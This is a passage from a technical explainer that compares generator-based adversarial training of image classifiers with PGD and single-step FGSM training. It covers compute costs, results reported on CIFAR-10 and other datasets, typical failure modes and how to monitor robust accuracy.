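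The code alternates between the two networks:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    # 1. update the generator; the classifier's weights stay fixed
    delta  = limit(G(x), eps)
    loss_G = -mean(cross_entropy(f(clip(x + delta)), y))
    update the weights of G

    # 2. update the classifier; the generator's weights stay fixed
    delta  = limit(G(x), eps)          # no gradient into G
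    loss_f = mean(cross_entropy(f(clip(x + delta)), y))
    update the weights of f
```

The next table gives the compute per training image. As before, $g$ is the compute for a forward pass through the generator. Single-step adversarial training replaces PGD with one FGSM step.

| Training method | Finding the perturbation | Updating the classifier | Total if $g=1$ | Total if $g=6.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
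| Ordinary | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Single-step | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Generator, alternating updates | $4g+2$ | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| 10-step PGD | 20 | 3 | 23 | 23 |

The generator takes less compute than 10-step PGD if $g$ is below 4.5. For the usual ResNet generator against ResNet-50, $g$ is about 6.5, so using it would make adversarial training slower than using 10-step PGD.

With a separate generator update on every batch, this loop always takes more compute than single-step training, however small the generator is. Each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, and FGSM needs only those two passes to compute its perturbation. One backward pass can instead update both networks if the gradient's sign is reversed for the generator. This reduces the total to $3g+3$ units, which is less than single-step training only if $g$ is below two thirds. Another option is to update the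 generator on every tenth batch, which takes 4.5 units at $g=1$ but gives the classifier more time to outpace the generator.

### Generators with and without gradients

The most informative experiment is in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with three kinds of generator. The first received only the image. The second also received the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image. The third ran the second generator twice, with a new gradient for the second pass. The table's results come from a poster on the same work, *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, and each accuracy is the worst of five runs.

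| Training method | Time per epoch | Relative to ordinary | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 107 s | 1.0 | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 1,311 s | 12.3 | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Generator, image only | 294 s | 2.8 | 94.5% | 0.01% |
| Generator, image and gradient | 618 s | 5.8 | 85.8% | 51.2% |
| The same, two passes | 805 s | 7.6 | 85.4% | 54.3% |

The image-only generator is the kind people usually have in mind as a replacement for PGD. Training with it was 4.5 times faster than training with PGD, but the resulting classifier had no robustness. The classifier's high clean accuracy was a warning sign, because the methods that did produce robustness lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

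The gradient-fed generators did much better. The two-pass version beat PGD training by 7 points in 39% less time. However, these networks need the classifier's gradient for every perturbation, which makes them closer to learned attack optimisers than to plain generators. PGD training could also save time by using fewer steps. If it used ten steps, as the timings suggest, each step took about 120 seconds per epoch. PGD training would then take as long as the one-pass version with about four steps, and as long as the two-pass version with about six steps. The poster doesn't include either control.

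Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, had already tried a generator that takes gradients as input. Their method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.5% to 80.3%, and the classifier resisted single-step attacks better than one trained with FGSM. But they tested only single-step attacks, so the experiment gives little evidence of robustness to PGD. Clean accuracy may have risen simply because the perturbations acted as data augmentation for a small network trained with no other regularisation.

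Training with the generator took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method. Based on the layer sizes, the generator needs about 110 million multiply-adds per image and the classifier 28 million, so $g$ is about 4. With that value, all the passes in the published algorithm add up to about 3.5 times the computation of the fast gradient method, which explains the longer training time.

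### Results under stronger attacks

Other researchers tried to make the perturbations more varied. *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses a generator that runs repeatedly and takes random noise as an extra input. The generator in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) takes only noise as input. It learns to push the classifier's internal features for a perturbed batch away from those for the clean batch, while the classifier learns to keep the two sets close.

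The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8, as collected by Baytaş and Deb. Some rows come from other papers, so the classifiers and training schedules may differ.

| Training method | Clean | 10-step PGD | 100-step PGD | 100-step Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | 78.9% | 39.7% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, two passes | 85.4% | – | 52.1% | 57.1% |
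| Baytaş and Deb | 94.2% | 65.2% | 48.6% | 27.5% |

Under 10-step PGD, the classifier trained with the noise-only generator has 18 points more robust accuracy than the PGD-trained classifier, and it loses hardly any accuracy on clean images. Its lead shrinks to 3 points with 100 steps, and under the Carlini–Wagner attack it is 19 points behind. The PGD-trained classifier loses only 2 points when the number of steps rises from 10 to 100. An accuracy that keeps falling as the attack gets stronger usually means that adversarial examples still exist but take longer to find.

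The results on two other datasets are better. On CIFAR-100, the lowest accuracy that Baytaş and Deb report for their classifier is 38.3%, compared with 22.4% for PGD training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures are 46.3% and 40.4%. But accuracy still falls steadily from the weakest attack to the strongest, so AutoAttack, which the comparison doesn't include, could lower these figures further. AutoAttack's developers ran it on more than 50 published models and got a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one.

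In the same experiments, Baytaş and Deb trained AdvGAN from scratch against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier. It reduced accuracy only from 87.3% to 85.0%, while PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 45.3%. An attacker as weak as this AdvGAN would give the classifier almost nothing to learn from in adversarial training, but other generators have come much closer to PGD on defended classifiers.

### How the training fails

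A generator can fall behind the classifier. Lee and colleagues note that the generator stays near its best weights only if the classifier changes slowly enough. Their settings seem to work against this, because the generator's learning rate was 0.000001 and the classifier's was 0.001. Adam, the optimiser they used, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so the generator's weights moved about a thousand times more slowly than the classifier's.

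In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) trained MNIST classifiers in alternation with a small generator, then trained a new generator against each finished classifier. The new generator caused errors on at most 3.2% of images at budgets of up to 38 grey levels, but on 89.7% at 51 levels. At 51 levels, then, the classifier was not robust even to the type of network it had trained with.

They also tried a loss that makes the classifier anticipate the generator's next update. If $F(w,\theta)$ is the average loss on perturbed images, the classifier minimises

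$$F(w,\theta)+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\right\|^2.$$

The second term is large when a small change to the generator would raise the loss quickly, so it steers the classifier away from weights that the generator could soon exploit. It cut the error at 51 levels from 89.7% to 36.4%. It made little difference at the two smallest budgets, and the two methods performed about the same on CIFAR-10. The term requires second derivatives, which lengthen training.

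A classifier can also become robust to the generator but remain vulnerable to other attacks. On CIFAR-10, Hamm and Mehra found that gradient-based attacks were still very effective against classifiers trained with their generator. Training with Jiang and colleagues' image-only generator probably had the same result, although their poster doesn't report the classifier's accuracy against the generator itself. A larger generator, or one that also takes gradients as input, may help, but more updates to the same generator probably won't.

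Finally, the perturbations can become too similar. If the generator adds nearly the same pattern to every image, the classifier only has to learn to ignore that pattern, and it may forget the old pattern when the generator switches to a new one. Hamm and Mehra saw this forgetting in a related experiment, where they repeatedly attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM and retrained it on the adversarial examples. At a budget of about 26 grey levels, the classifier from the second round misclassified 1.0% of the second round's adversarial examples but 90.4% of the first round's. Including some perturbations from older generators in each batch is an easy precaution.

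A generator given random input can still produce perturbations that are much alike. Baytaş and Deb found that a tanh output pushed most values to the limit of the perturbation budget and made the perturbations less diverse, so they used clipping instead. Their generator also doesn't take the image as input, so the classifier trains only on universal perturbations and never on ones fitted to individual images. This may be why it does so badly under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

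### Monitoring robust accuracy during training

The training loss can't reveal these failures, because it is low whenever the generator fails to fool the model. The user needs a separate measure of robust accuracy from the start of training.

One way to track robustness during training is to set aside 1,000 training images and attack them with 20-step PGD after every epoch. This takes 40,000 units of compute, about 9% of a CIFAR-10 epoch with a generator at $g=1$. The log should also include accuracy on clean images, on images perturbed by the current generator, and on FGSM examples. AutoAttack is too slow to run every epoch. At 7,400 forward passes per image, 500 images would take up to 3.7 million passes, or the compute of about eight epochs. It makes more sense to run it at a few checkpoints and on the final model.

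If the classifier's accuracy is high against the generator's attacks but low against PGD, the next step is to freeze the classifier and keep training a copy of the generator against it.

| Further observation | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The copy soon fools the classifier | The generator was lagging | More generator updates per batch, or a slower classifier |
| The copy still fails | This type of generator can't find the remaining weaknesses | Gradient input or another architecture |
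| Perturbations work equally well after a swap between images and look alike | Diversity has shrunk | Noise input, older generators in the mix |
| PGD accuracy collapses but FGSM accuracy stays high | The classifier has learned to mislead single gradient steps | PGD steps in training, or a return to an earlier checkpoint |

The images used for monitoring should not come from the test set, because picking the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images will overestimate how robust the classifier is. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using 45,000 of CIFAR-10's training images for training and 5,000 for tuning.

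### The cheaper rival

In *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that single-step adversarial training can work much better than earlier results had suggested. They changed the starting point to a random perturbation within the budget. The code takes one FGSM step from there and clips the result back into the budget. The resulting classifiers were about as robust to PGD as classifiers trained with PGD.

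Goodwin and colleagues tried the same idea with an L2 budget. On two GPUs, single-step training took 2.9 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.1 hours for seven-step PGD. On a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into nine groups, it took 40 hours instead of 128. Under a test attack of 20-step PGD with ten restarts, single-step training gave higher accuracy than seven-step training at small budgets but lower accuracy at larger ones.

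The main weakness of FGSM adversarial training is that it can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or so, accuracy under PGD can drop to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. The invented losses below show how this can happen for one image as the perturbation moves along the gradient's direction.

| Size of the change (grey levels) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
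|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the failure | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss after the failure | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Before the failure, a single step of 8 levels finds the highest loss. Afterwards, the same step lands beyond the peak, where the loss is only 0.2, so training appears complete. PGD takes steps of 2 levels and reaches the peak at 4. Training a classifier with single-step attacks can therefore cause those attacks to miss the highest loss, and much the same can happen with a generator.

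A random start makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. Goodwin and colleagues tested each classifier at its best checkpoint, which would hide any later collapse. For single-step training on CIFAR-10, that checkpoint came after 1.4 of the 2.9 hours, but the timings don't show whether robustness then fell gradually or all at once. The remedy is the same PGD check that a generator needs. On CIFAR-10, it raises the computation for single-step training from 5 to 5.8 units per image, still well below the 9 units for a generator with $g=1$.

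"Free" adversarial training, which Goodwin and colleagues also describe, takes even less compute. It uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats every batch several times so the perturbation can build up. Dividing the number of epochs by the number of repeats keeps the total compute close to that of ordinary training.

A plain generator is no longer clearly faster than these methods. Single-step training took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training in Goodwin and colleagues' experiments. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, training with the image-only generator took 2.8 times as long and produced no robustness. The networks and hardware differed, so the ratios are only a rough guide, but the number of passes supports the same conclusion.

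A gradient-fed network might still be worth the time it takes if it makes the classifier more robust than PGD training does, as Jiang and colleagues report. In the time their two-pass version takes, a user could run single-step training about three times or train with more PGD steps. The network would have to beat both alternatives under AutoAttack, on the same classifier and with the same total training time.

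Some later work uses the learned network differently. *LAS-AT* (2022) trains a network to choose an attack strategy for each image, instead of using one hand-set strategy for all of them. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) trains a noise generator to make a classifier robust to several types of attack, because running all of those attacks during training adds a lot of compute. Someone who only needs robustness to one L∞ budget should start with single-step training and regular PGD checks, then move to multi-step PGD if robustness collapses or falls short.
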